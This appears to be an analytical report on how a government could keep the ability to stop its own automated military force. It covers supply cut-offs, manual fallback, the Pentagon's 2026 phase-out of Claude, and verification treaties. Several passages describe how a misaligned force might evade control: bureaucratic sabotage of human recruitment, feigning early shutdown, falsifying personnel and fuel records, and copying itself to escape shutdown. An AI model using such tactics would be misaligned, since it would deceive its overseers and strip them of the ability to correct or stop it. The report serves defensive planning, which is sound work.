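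An automated force might be able to stop the rebuilding of a human one without violence. Its software could reject good applicants over minor errors, send spare parts to the wrong base or schedule the best instructors for other duties. Each problem would look like ordinary bureaucracy. If such delays increased the time it takes to double the number of instructors from 12 months to 15, a president starting with 100 of them would need 8.3 years to rebuild the force instead of 6.6.

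Ordinary efficiency measures can create this opening unintentionally. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), the Selective Service System requests funds for about 100 full-time staff and plans to use more AI to detect fraud, verify identities and process documents. Under its *Fiscal Year 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* (2026), the agency aims to end manual work on registration compliance by fiscal year 2027. These are sensible ways to save money, and nothing suggests that the agency's software is disloyal. But if a faction used its automated force's software for the same tasks, the force would have some control over who could join the humans meant to override it.

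The junta could look for interference by training two similar groups of 100 recruits. One would use the normal software for applications, supplies and scheduling, while the other would use paper and human clerks. If the paper group finished sooner or lost fewer good recruits, the software would be slowing the rebuild, whether deliberately or because somebody had configured it badly. If the groups did equally well, the junta would learn less, because an automated force trying to hide its intentions might interfere only once the rebuild was large enough to threaten it.

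A rebuild can also provoke the attack it is meant to guard against. If the machines have aims of their own and expect humans to be able to stop them in 21 months, they have a reason to act before then. Human officers may do the same if a new force threatens their position. The danger is greatest when the new force has grown enough to be noticed but is still too small to fight.

A faction could avoid signaling a change of plan by keeping a training school open from the start of automation. With 1,000 instructors and a new class every year, the school would be a familiar part of the state. But the faction would have to pay for soldiers and police it didn't seem to need, and a ruler who fears a coup may not want 1,000 experienced officers teaching people how to disable his automated guards.

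## Human control of power, communications and supply

Cutting off the machines' supplies could stop them in days, long before the faction could rebuild a human force. The faction first needs to know who can physically cut each supply, whether they can do so without cutting off everyone else, and how long the machines could run on what they have stored. The answers below are rough and apply to present-day equipment.

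| Input | Who can physically cut it | Can they cut off the force alone? | How long stocks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Grid operators, substation crews | By district, seldom by user | Under an hour in a small drone, days at a depot with generators |
| Fuel | Depot crews, tanker drivers | Yes, if the force has its own tanks | Days to weeks |
| Spare parts | Warehouse staff, factories, customs officers | Yes, by type of part | Weeks to months |
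| Ammunition | Armoury staff | Yes | Until the force fires it |
| Data links | Network and satellite companies | Often, by terminal | Nothing to store |
| Computing | Data-centre staff | Yes, by building or account | No reserve for remote computers, no limit for chips on board |
| Software updates | Whoever holds the keys that approve them | Yes, by version | Months or years, because old versions keep working |

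The people officially in charge of power, communications and supply may not be able to cut them off. If a grid operator sends commands through software that the automated force maintains, the force can block them. A technician standing next to the circuit breaker can still cut the power by hand. The faction should therefore list the people who can reach each breaker, valve and locked cage, and have someone watch them operate it.

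### How long people must hold the cut-off point

Endurance is how long an automated force can operate after people cut its outside supplies. A cut works only if

holding time > endurance

where holding time is how long people can stop the machines from restoring the supply.

Suppose the junta's main depot charges the capital's drones from the grid and stores enough generator fuel for 72 hours. Loyal soldiers seize the substation that supplies the depot, switch off the line and hold the building for 24 hours before the machines retake it. The drones patrol as usual throughout, because the depot still has 48 hours of fuel left. The soldiers needed to hold the substation for 72 hours, and their attempt has revealed it as a target that the machines can now guard.

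The junta could change either number. If human tanker crews never let the depot stock more than 18 hours of fuel, the same 24-hour hold would succeed with six hours to spare. But a foreign enemy who bombed the road to the depot would also have to wait only 18 hours for the fuel to run out, so the armed forces will want large stocks for good military reasons.

Endurance also depends on what the machines do after the cut. If the depot has a stock S and uses it at a rate r, and some other source such as solar panels covers a fraction f of what it uses, then

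endurance = S / (r × (1 − f))

On stored fuel alone, the depot can run for 72 hours after the line is cut. If it grounds half its drones and so halves its consumption, it can run for 144 hours. If solar panels cover a third of its normal consumption, it can run for 108 hours, and if they cover all of it, cutting the line will not shut it down. An inspector who measured the fuel tanks but missed the solar panels would underestimate how long the depot can run.

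A machine stops when it runs out of any essential input, so people can stop it soonest by cutting off the input that will run out first. However, some units last longer than others. Suppose 27 of 30 equally large depots have 20 hours of fuel and the other three have 72. After a 24-hour cut, a tenth of the force is still running, which may be enough to defeat the faction. The faction therefore needs to know how long its longest-lasting units can run, as well as the average.

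Human engineers could measure endurance by disconnecting one depot without warning, checking the fuel level with a dipstick and timing how long the machines keep running. A misaligned force might shut down early to seem more dependent than it is, so the engineers should also look for unrecorded stocks. The junta loses the use of the depot during the test, which makes it reluctant to test the depots that matter most.

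### Holding a site may take armed people

Cutting off supplies may also require human force, because people may have to fight for a substation. The two methods may therefore need the same soldiers from the junta's 8,000.

Suppose the junta gives each of these two routes a 50% chance of success. If they were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If both depend entirely on whether the same soldiers reach the same buildings, the chance is 50%, the same as for one route alone.

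The faction doesn't need to guard a cut in power, communications or supply if the machines cannot reverse it. A crew could remove a part that the machines cannot make, and the holding time would be however long the machines need to find another one. Stopping motor shipments from a foreign factory also requires no guards, although the force might run for months on the motors it has. The faction can't quickly reverse some of these cuts either. Large power transformers can take years to replace, and the city would also have to wait for a replacement.

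### Starlink and private control of a link

Cutting data links is attractive because a force cannot store them. The links may also belong to someone outside the faction. Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to share drone video and control some of its robots. In September 2022 Musk refused to switch on coverage near Crimea, which Ukraine wanted to guide explosive sea drones towards Russian warships. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected this.

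Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered a real cut in coverage in the same month, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the south, and that at least a hundred terminals lost their connection. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, but nobody disputes that the company could have cut coverage.

SpaceX can also restrict service selectively. In February 2026 it and the Ukrainian government began limiting service in Ukraine to registered terminals, which cut off many that Russian troops had been using and left registered Ukrainian ones working. Accidental outages can be broader. In July 2025 a software failure took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Brovdi, the Ukrainian drone commander, said it was down along the whole front.

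If a president's drones depend on a satellite link run by an outside company, asking the company to cut the link could be the best way to stop them. Patrol robots cannot retake a satellite, so his people would not have to defend a building against them. But he would have to persuade the company that the request came from him, and it might decide to support the drones or his rivals instead. It could also cut the link when he needed it. An assessor should record who can switch off each link, whether that person has agreed to do so on request, and how long the request takes in a rehearsal. The assessor should also use the rehearsal to check what the machines do without the link, because robots designed to keep working through jamming may also keep working after a deliberate cut.

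### Running essential services by hand

The faction still has to provide light and water when the power or software fails. Manual fallback is people's ability to run a system by hand when its automation is unavailable or untrusted. Two well-known cyberattacks show how it has worked.

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. At one of them, an operator watched the cursor on his screen move by itself and open circuit breakers, and the attackers locked him out when he tried to intervene. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also damaged the equipment that carried commands to substations, so staff could not close the breakers from the control room. Technicians drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within one to six hours.

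The operator at the screen could no longer override the system, but the technicians in the vans still could. The companies had old equipment with working manual controls and enough people who knew how to use them. Restoring power took much less time than repairing the automation, and staff had to operate some substations by hand for months.

The technicians had an easier job than the junta's technicians would, because no robots guarded the substations and the hackers did not interfere with the manual repairs, though a more careful attacker might. A year later, hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The security researcher Joe Slowik later argued that they had also tried to disable protective equipment so that restoring power by hand would cause physical damage. That part of the attack failed, but a misaligned force that expected people to take over by hand could prepare in the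 same way, so crews need to check the safety equipment before they switch anything back on.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, had to manage without its computers after a ransomware attack on 19 March 2019. Ransomware locks files until the victim pays. Hydro refused to pay, disconnected its network and told its plants to switch to manual operation. Workers used printed order lists, and some people came out of retirement because they remembered how to do the job on paper.

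The smelters kept running almost normally. The division that shapes aluminium into products fell to about half its usual output at first. A week after the attack, most of the division was back to 70–80%, but its building systems unit had almost stopped. The company took weeks to restore its production systems and longer to restore some office systems, and it postponed its first-quarter results until June. It estimated that the attack cost 550 to 650 million kroner, or roughly $70 million, in the first half of 2019.

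Hydro's average output would have been a poor guide to what it could still do, because one unit had almost stopped while the smelters ran almost normally. A faction should therefore measure manual fallback separately for each essential service. It should switch off the automation and record how long people take to start working by hand, how much of normal output they reach and how many days they can keep it up. The tests should include a night and a weekend, when the people who remember the old method may be at home. Operators who rarely practise working by hand will also lose the skill, as pilots do when they rarely fly manually.

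In December 2025, CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in several other countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and breakers. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, plan for AI failures and make sure those failures don't stop essential operations. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it. The advice is sensible, but it is voluntary and sets no minimum time that a plant should be able to run by hand.

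Electricity grids have stricter rules for a related problem, restarting after a total blackout. In North America, mandatory standards require transmission operators to have a restart plan and to test each generator it relies on for a black start (a start without grid power) at least once every three years. Britain aims to be able, by the end of 2026, to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days.

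These rules come closer to what a faction needs, because they require a working generator or a number of hours instead of a written policy. But a generator can pass a black-start test with all its control software running. The president would have to add the condition that nobody may use any computer the automated force maintains.

### How dependence discourages using the switch

A faction that depends on its force may not dare to stop it, and a simple formula shows how strong this deterrent is. Let p be the probability that the force is out of control, L the loss if it is and the faction does nothing, C the cost of cutting its supplies, and q the chance that the cut works if the force is out of control. Cutting is worthwhile when

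p × q × L > C, or p > C / (q × L)

Suppose the president would lose 100 if an uncontrolled drone force overthrew him. In the first year, his police can do the drones' work, so he would lose only 2 by cutting the drones off. If the cut is sure to work, he should make it once he thinks there is more than a 2% chance that he has lost control. By the third year, the drones also guard the food depots and direct traffic, so he would lose 60 by cutting them off and should wait until he is 60% sure. If the cut then has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold rises to 120%, so he would not make the cut even if he were certain that he had lost control.

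These numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them. The more a faction relies on its automated force, the stronger the evidence it needs before switching the force off, and the longer it will wait for that evidence. A misaligned force could therefore delay a shutdown without disabling the switch, by taking on more useful work, just as a loyal force would.

The longer a depot can run on its own fuel, the more a power cut harms residents, because the cut has to last until the machines stop. If the president cuts power to a whole district to stop a depot with 72 hours of fuel, the residents lose power for three days. Their phone masts may fail within hours, and hospitals need fuel for their own generators. The residents would probably be in trouble well before the drones stopped.

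On 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and operators restored almost all of it by the next morning. Spain's main business federation estimated the economic cost at 1.6 billion euros, and several people died, some from generator fumes. A three-day blackout would probably do much more harm per day, because so many backup supplies would run out. Avoiding such harm is the main reason to build separate power lines for the automated force, so that people could switch off the depot without cutting power to the hospital.

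Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect dependence on AI to go much further. They argue that competition forces companies to hand decisions to AI, because those that refuse fall behind. AI then sets a pace that only more AI can match, and people lose the skills they would need to take charge again. Eventually, they claim, nobody will be able to remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets "without risking collapse", just as people cannot shut off power grids without immense harm. Armed forces face the same pressure, because a country that removed AI from its military would be weaker than its rivals.

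In the formula, this claim means that C will keep rising until no realistic suspicion could justify the cut. The mechanism is plausible, and each step looks reasonable to the people taking it. But Hendrycks and his co-authors offer it as a forecast. They don't measure how dependent any industry or army has become, or say how much dependence would be too much.

The manual fallback cases are evidence that automation does not inevitably remove people's ability to work without it. Norsk Hydro had built its business around computers for decades, yet it still produced a great deal of aluminium after losing them overnight, because some people, including retired workers, remembered the old methods. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this kind of knowledge to disappear. If the retired workers had died ten years earlier, the case might have supported that argument instead.

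Competition may not always push states towards automation. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy. A state that expects its enemies to attack its data centres has a selfish reason to keep people who can manage without them. That reason is weaker for a president whose main rivals are inside the government.

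### Replacing a supplier at the Pentagon

The US military's attempt to remove Anthropic's Claude AI models in 2026 is a rare measure of how long such a removal takes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the models since 2024. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk the same day.

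The deadline then moved twice. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces the changes through memos from the department's chief information officer, each of which set a deadline 180 days from its own date.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban | 27 August |
| 6 March | First memo | 2 September |
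| 2 April | Second memo | 29 September |
| 10 September | A senior official says about 90% of the work has moved | 29 September |
| 5 October | The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products | Passed |

Removal therefore took up to 220 days, 39 more than the original deadline allowed. The official on 10 September was Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), he was speaking about classified systems and said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Maven is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, and the data company Palantir runs it.

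Several people familiar with the matter gave a different account in a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They said the department was still using Claude in the week before its announcement, including in military operations against Iran. Multiple sources said Claude was built into Palantir's platform. Some of these people spoke anonymously, and Michael had a reason to say that the change was going well, so the public record doesn't establish when Maven stopped using Claude.

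Part of the delay was ordinary bureaucracy. Breaking Defense found that the Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. Finding out where Claude was being used was harder, because software companies buy from one another and someone using an application may not know that it relies on Anthropic. More than four months after the ban, an Air Force laboratory was still asking its contractors to find every use and report back by 1 August.

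Before a crisis, a faction can test whether it knows which of its systems depend on a particular model. It could ask its staff for a complete list of those systems, then block the model in one district for a day. If something breaks that isn't on the list, the faction has found a dependence it didn't know about. It could also record how long the staff take to produce the list, because they would need the list before they could remove the model safely.

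CBS News reported that under a Pentagon memo on phasing out Anthropic's products, the chief information officer could grant exemptions but would consider them only for mission-critical activities. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that officials were to remove the products first from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Such exemptions are reasonable if the aim is to avoid disrupting a war. But an assessor should count them as a warning sign, because losing control would do the most damage in the activities that a faction cannot interrupt.

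Dependence on an automated system can deter its users from cutting it off. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth set the deadline. The Pentagon regarded Claude's supplier as a national security risk but still used its models, because analysts relied on Claude to sort through large amounts of information. Lauren Kahn, who worked with Horowitz on the aircraft-identification experiment, told the BBC that the time it took to remove the models showed that such tools "are not just plug and play".

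The Pentagon had several advantages that the president would lack. Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, the software did not resist, and there were plenty of substitutes. Until recently Claude had been the only AI model on the classified network, but Valinsky (2026) reports in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* that by 1 May the department had agreements with seven other companies. Michael said afterwards that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", whoever made it.

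The 220-day figure is for replacing Claude with other companies' AI, which left the Pentagon just as dependent on AI as before. A faction that wants to return the work to humans may need longer. An emergency stop would probably have been much faster, if the Pentagon had believed that Claude was attacking it and accepted the disruption of blocking it.

Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic could not switch off what it had already delivered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found it undisputed that the company had no back door into the models it had supplied for national security work. Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used them, and its usage policy was a contract it had no technical means to enforce. Its restrictions on the Pentagon were therefore nominal, in the sense used for the president.

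Updates were the one supply Anthropic still controlled. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation of the company as a supply chain risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court relied partly on the fact that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The litigation was continuing in November, when the government opposed a rehearing. Withholding updates would stop a force slowly, because the old version keeps working. Sending an altered update could stop it much faster, if the customer installed it. A faction should therefore find out who can approve an update as well as who can stop one.

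A government can also take away a supplier's right to refuse. Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government direct private industry for national defence. A junta that counts on a private company to cut off its automated force in an emergency should consider what would happen if one of its members ordered the company not to.

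### Drastic options

These cuts work only if the force depends on particular depots, links and data centres. Software can copy itself, and an uncontrolled AI might do so to avoid a shutdown. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so stopping an AI that had spread further might mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a preliminary study for the think tank RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three options a government could in principle try quickly and on its own. Each would do serious harm or rely on unproven technology, and none is sure to work.

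A nuclear explosion high above the Earth would send out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. It would also damage power grids and other equipment that people need to survive, and another nuclear power might mistake it for the start of a war. Nobody knows how many of the targeted computers it would disable.

A global internet shutdown would disrupt payments, hospitals, transport and the communications that governments need to coordinate the response. It would also be difficult to carry out, because the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks in countries that might not cooperate, and its designers meant it to keep working when parts of it fail. Copies of the AI could also keep running on computers disconnected from the internet.

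Governments could instead release specialised AI to hunt a rogue AI or crowd it out of the computers it uses. This might do less damage than the other two options, but nobody has shown that it would work against a capable opponent.

Anyone choosing among these options would also have to be sure what they were fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants playing senior American officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible was a key need, because the international response depended on it. A president who had just lost control of his drones would face a similar problem, since drones hacked by a hostile government might behave in much the same way.

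For a faction, the drastic options are mainly a reason to act earlier. If its force can run only on computers in three guarded buildings, people may be able to stop it by cutting the power to those buildings. The faction should therefore keep a count of every place where the force's software can run, and treat an increase as a loss of control over supply. By the time it had to consider a global shutdown, it would be asking other governments to accept enormous damage to save it from its own force. If it used the hunter AI, it would also need a way to stop that.

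## Who can observe these measures, and how far to trust them

A count of data centres, soldiers or fuel tanks is only as reliable as the person who makes it. The president, his generals, any auditor he tolerates, neighbouring governments and the people who live under the drones all want to know whether he still controls his force. They see different things, and most have a reason to slant what they report.

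The ratings below are rough judgements. They assume the access that each observer usually has.

| Observer | Stop orders | Human share | Command chains | Rebuild time | Control of supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Fair: can order drills, but reads the results on the force's screens | Fair: can order musters, but officers pad the lists | Good: can send a courier and see who acts | Fair: can order an exercise, but hears hopeful estimates | Good: can watch someone open a breaker |
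| Officers and technicians | Good: stand next to the machines | Good: know who comes to work, at least locally | Fair: know only their own links | Good: know who can still teach | Good: operate the valves and switches |
| Legislators and auditors | Poor: seldom attend drills | Good: can compare pay with food and housing | Fair: can read the rules, but not test the radios | Fair: can check budgets and course records | Fair: can read contracts and visit some sites |
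| Foreign intelligence | Poor: cannot tell why a patrol stopped | Fair: can count barracks, but not decisions | Fair: can intercept radios, but not couriers | Fair: can see training grounds, but not skill | Fair: can map depots, but not who holds the keys |
| Treaty inspectors | Poor: have no right to order a stop | Fair: can count people at declared sites | Fair: receive charts of the command structure | Poor: receive lists of units, not instructors | Poor: have no right to inspect grids or software |
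| Journalists and the public | Poor: see only public failures | Fair: see who patrols, but not who works indoors | Poor: depend on leaks | Fair: notice recruiting and closed academies | Fair: notice blackouts and lost signals |

The faction's leader has the widest access. He can order a muster at midnight or watch an engineer open a breaker. But he seldom checks for himself, and people who want promotion tend to tell him that all is well. His statements to outsiders are also unreliable. He will usually exaggerate his control to discourage rivals, but if his drones bomb a village across the border, he may claim that they acted on their own.

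A sergeant knows how many of his 30 soldiers came to work this morning, and a mechanic knows which robots keep walking after someone presses the power switch. Few of them know much about other units. Officers can make money by overstating their troop numbers and win promotion by overstating their units' readiness. Technicians who fear for their jobs may exaggerate how much the machines need them.

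Auditors and legislators can compare records that no single officer controls, such as payrolls, food bills and fuel contracts, but only if the government lets them. In October 2017 the American command in Afghanistan restricted figures on the strength and losses of Afghan forces, at the Afghan government's request. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American watchdog, had been publishing those figures. Under a junta, an auditor who reports bad news risks punishment as well as loss of access, and a legislature full of loyalists may not look for problems.

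Foreign intelligence agencies can photograph barracks, listen to radios and pay informants. Their governments usually blame them more for missing a threat than for exaggerating one, and they keep much of what they learn secret to protect their sources. Rulers also stage displays for them. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same bombers past foreign guests more than once, and American analysts then greatly overestimated how many it would have.

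Treaty inspectors see what the host has agreed to show them. The inspectors' governments may understate a violation to preserve a treaty, or exaggerate it to justify leaving.

Residents notice whether a person or a robot patrols their street, and journalists can collect such reports from across a country. Since 2022, volunteers have counted tanks in Russian storage yards from commercial satellite pictures. But neither residents nor journalists see much of what happens indoors. Exiles who want a regime to fall may also pass on rumours that it has lost control.

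### Soldiers who exist only on paper

Two governments with powerful foreign backers got the human share badly wrong, even though it looks like the easiest measure because it only requires counting people.

By 2019 the United States had spent tens of billions of dollars on Afghan forces without knowing how many people were in them. That year SIGAR published a count of about 272,000 soldiers and police, taken from a new payroll system that linked salaries to biometric records such as fingerprints. This was roughly 42,000 fewer than an earlier count by the old method. The American command attributed the drop mainly to better counting.

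Even the new system could only show that a real person had once enrolled. Khalid Payenda, who was finance minister until shortly before Kabul fell, later told the BBC that most of the 300,000 troops and police on the government's books did not exist. He said commanders had left deserters and dead men on the lists and used their bank cards to draw their pay. He thought the true number might be less than a sixth of the official one, or fewer than 50,000. Payenda had a reason to blame the generals, so his estimate may be too low. President Biden used the official figure on 8 July 2021, when he contrasted 300,000 well-equipped Afghan troops with about 75,000 Taliban. Kabul fell on 15 August, partly because of the missing soldiers but also because many of the real ones had stopped fighting.

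In November 2014, five months after the Iraqi army collapsed at Mosul, Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi told parliament that an investigation had found 50,000 non-existent soldiers in four divisions. Some real soldiers had also paid their officers part of their wages to be allowed to stay at home, and they would have passed a fingerprint check.

Errors this large could reverse the junta's conclusions. It has 8,000 armed people on its books and needs 5,400 to hold 30 sites, so it falls short if more than about a third of those people exist only on paper. If a fifth do, it still has enough, with 6,400, but if two-fifths do, it has only 4,800.

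Automation makes this fraud harder to detect. In an ordinary army, a unit missing half its soldiers leaves gaps that somebody eventually notices, such as an empty checkpoint. If robots staff the checkpoint, an officer can dismiss his soldiers, keep their names on the payroll and collect their pay for years. The work still gets done, so the junta would not find out until it called for the soldiers.

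### Units that are ready only in reports

Even soldiers who do exist may be unable to do what their commanders report. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College cite an earlier study which found that the Army required company commanders to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. No commander could do all of it, so any report of full completion was false. Officers told Wong and Gerras that they signed off such requirements anyway, and many had stopped thinking of it as lying. These conversations are better evidence of how false reporting happens than of how common it is.

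Mobilisation for a war can show that such reports were too optimistic. In late 1990 the US Army called up three National Guard combat brigades for the Gulf War. GAO's review the following year found that the brigades had understated in their peacetime reports how much more training they needed. They had expected to be ready after 40 days or less. One of them, the 48th Infantry Brigade from Georgia, mobilised on 30 November, and the Army certified it as ready 90 days later, on 28 February, the day the fighting stopped.

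A president who dismisses officers for poor readiness will soon receive very few reports of it. He would learn more by sending someone who does not work for the officers being judged to choose 20 soldiers from a barracks and count how many can disable a patrol robot within five minutes.

### When the automated force keeps the records

An auditor can often catch officers' false reports by comparing their accounts, because one officer may inflate his numbers while another forgets to. Software that handles all the accounts can make false numbers consistent.

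Suppose the president asks how many guards live at his eastern barracks. The payroll lists 800, the cameras at the gate recorded 800 faces this week, and a drone photograph shows 800 people on parade. If all three records pass through the command software, they amount to one source, and it belongs to the force that the guards are supposed to stop. A misaligned force would have a reason to report 800 guards when there were 300, so that the president saw no need to recruit. It might also underreport the fuel in its own tanks.

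Most checks that avoid this problem are old-fashioned. In a physical muster, officers from other units call names from a printed list and look at each face. All the barracks should do this in the same hour, so that none can lend its soldiers to another. Captains in early modern French armies cheated at musters by hiring stand-ins, known as *passe-volants*, to fill the ranks for the day. Also asking each soldier to do part of his job would catch most stand-ins.

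Assembling all 8,000 people disrupts a lot of work, so the junta might summon 100 chosen at random. If 70 come, the best estimate is that 5,600 of the 8,000 exist. But with a sample that small, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 4,900 to 6,300, so the junta still wouldn't know whether it had the 5,400 it needs. A sample of 100 can expose a massive fraud, but when the estimate is this close to 5,400, the junta needs a much larger sample or a full muster.

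Food and housing records come from people outside the military chain of command. If a baker delivers 300 loaves a day to a barracks with 800 names on its payroll, some of those soldiers may not exist. The auditor should take the number of loaves from the baker's own delivery book, not from the orders that the force's software placed. Officers can buy food for imaginary soldiers and sell it, so the auditor should also check beds, water use and rubbish.

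Imagery helps if it comes from a camera the force doesn't run, such as one on a commercial satellite or one held by a person on a hill, and reaches the president without crossing the force's network. It can show whether the barracks has lights on and cars outside, but not whether the people inside know how to disable anything. Any of these checks can mislead, but they are unlikely to produce the same wrong number because they fail for different reasons, such as a baker lying or clouds blocking the view.

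### What rivals used to let each other count

European governments once allowed their rivals to check some of this. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Every year each member gave the others a chart of its command structure, with the location, authorised personnel and equipment of its units. Inspectors could arrive on 36 hours' notice, and the host had no right to refuse an inspection of a declared site.

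A separate political agreement in 1992 added limits on troop numbers but left out organisations whose peacetime job was internal security. For the president, those would be the palace guard and the police, the people whose disappearance matters most.

The Vienna Document, a set of commitments among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, covers similar subjects. It limits how often states may hold very large exercises, but not how many troops or weapons they may have. Its 2011 version provides for a yearly exchange of data on command structure, personnel and major weapons. Each state must accept up to three inspections a year, plus a quota of visits to check whether units match their descriptions.

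An inspector with these rights could discover that a brigade with 4,000 declared posts had only 600 people, or that a formation had disappeared from the chart. But he would need new rules to check whether three headquarters relied on one radio network, or whether the 600 people would obey an order to attack their own side's machines.

The existing rules have largely stopped working where they would matter most. Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007 and left in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty. The Vienna Document is still in place, but Russia stopped supplying its yearly data in 2023. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note.

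### The same drone, piloted or autonomous

Even a complete set of treaties for counting tanks would reveal little about whether a person or software controls a drone. Tanks are large, easy to recognize and need a factory to build, whereas a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software. An operator may also be able to switch between the two modes in flight.

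Journalists who follow the subject closely cannot settle whether the weapons in use are remotely controlled or fully autonomous. In November 2026, as governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*, an AFP story published in The Straits Times as the talks opened, said Russia was "reportedly" using fully autonomous drones in Ukraine to deadly effect. The wreckage may not show which account is right. According to Anews, a Turkish outlet, public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

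Radio signals give a clue to whether a person is flying a drone, because a pilot needs a link to it. But both armies in Ukraine also fly drones by hand through fibre-optic cables, which emit no signal to intercept. An autonomous drone may also keep a radio link to send back pictures.

Counting pilots can set an upper limit on how many drones people are flying. If radar shows 500 drones in the air at once and the unit has 40 pilots who can each fly one, people are flying at most 40 of them. An observer who found 500 pilots could conclude much less, since the pilots might only approve what the software has chosen.

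Diplomats have tried to avoid the problem by defining autonomous weapons according to what they can do. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the expert talks in September 2026, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers built it for. A drone with an autonomous mode would count even if a pilot always flew it. This is a sensible definition, but an inspector would have to examine the software to apply it, and an update could add the capability after the inspection. In the same session, Türkiye put on record that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data.

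Fujimoto and Benz compare the difficulty of verifying military AI with that of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a formal verification system. They blame the variety of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills around the world, and technology that also has civilian uses. Military AI shares all of these obstacles, and software also changes quickly and has no physical form. They propose tamper-resistant monitoring of the computing that armed forces use for AI, provided research first confirms that more computing brings more risk. Such monitoring could indicate how powerful a system was but not whether it would obey its commander, because obedience need not depend on power.

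*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not threaten their existence, also describes verification as unsolved. It says that several technical questions must be answered before countries can prove to one another that their AI systems have particular properties. It adds that a deal between several countries may allow stronger guarantees than one country could give alone.

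### What governments agreed in Geneva

The Geneva talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement, and governments could have used those elements to require reports on human control.

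The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) calls on states to operate autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command and to ensure that the weapons cannot significantly change their own mission parameters without human intervention. States should also ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy or deactivate itself. That wording would allow a weapon that nobody could recall, as long as it eventually shut itself down.

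None of the draft's provisions would require a state to tell other states how much control its people have, or to let outsiders watch a test. The draft requires internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the laws of war. It also encourages states to exchange legal review practices, but a president could comply with both provisions without publishing anything.

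The group adopted its final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. The chair told that meeting that the final version covers topics including human judgement, risk reduction and accountability, but he did not mention reporting between states. Russia's delegate said that states should decide the specific forms and methods of human control for themselves.

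Late changes also made the text less useful to anyone who wants evidence. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts, and that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct why a system acted as it did, which an auditor would need to find out whether a drone ignored an order or never received one. The final version also refers only to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, where earlier versions referred to international law in general. That narrower law usually wouldn't cover a ruler's police robots, because using them to arrest his own cabinet is not an armed conflict.

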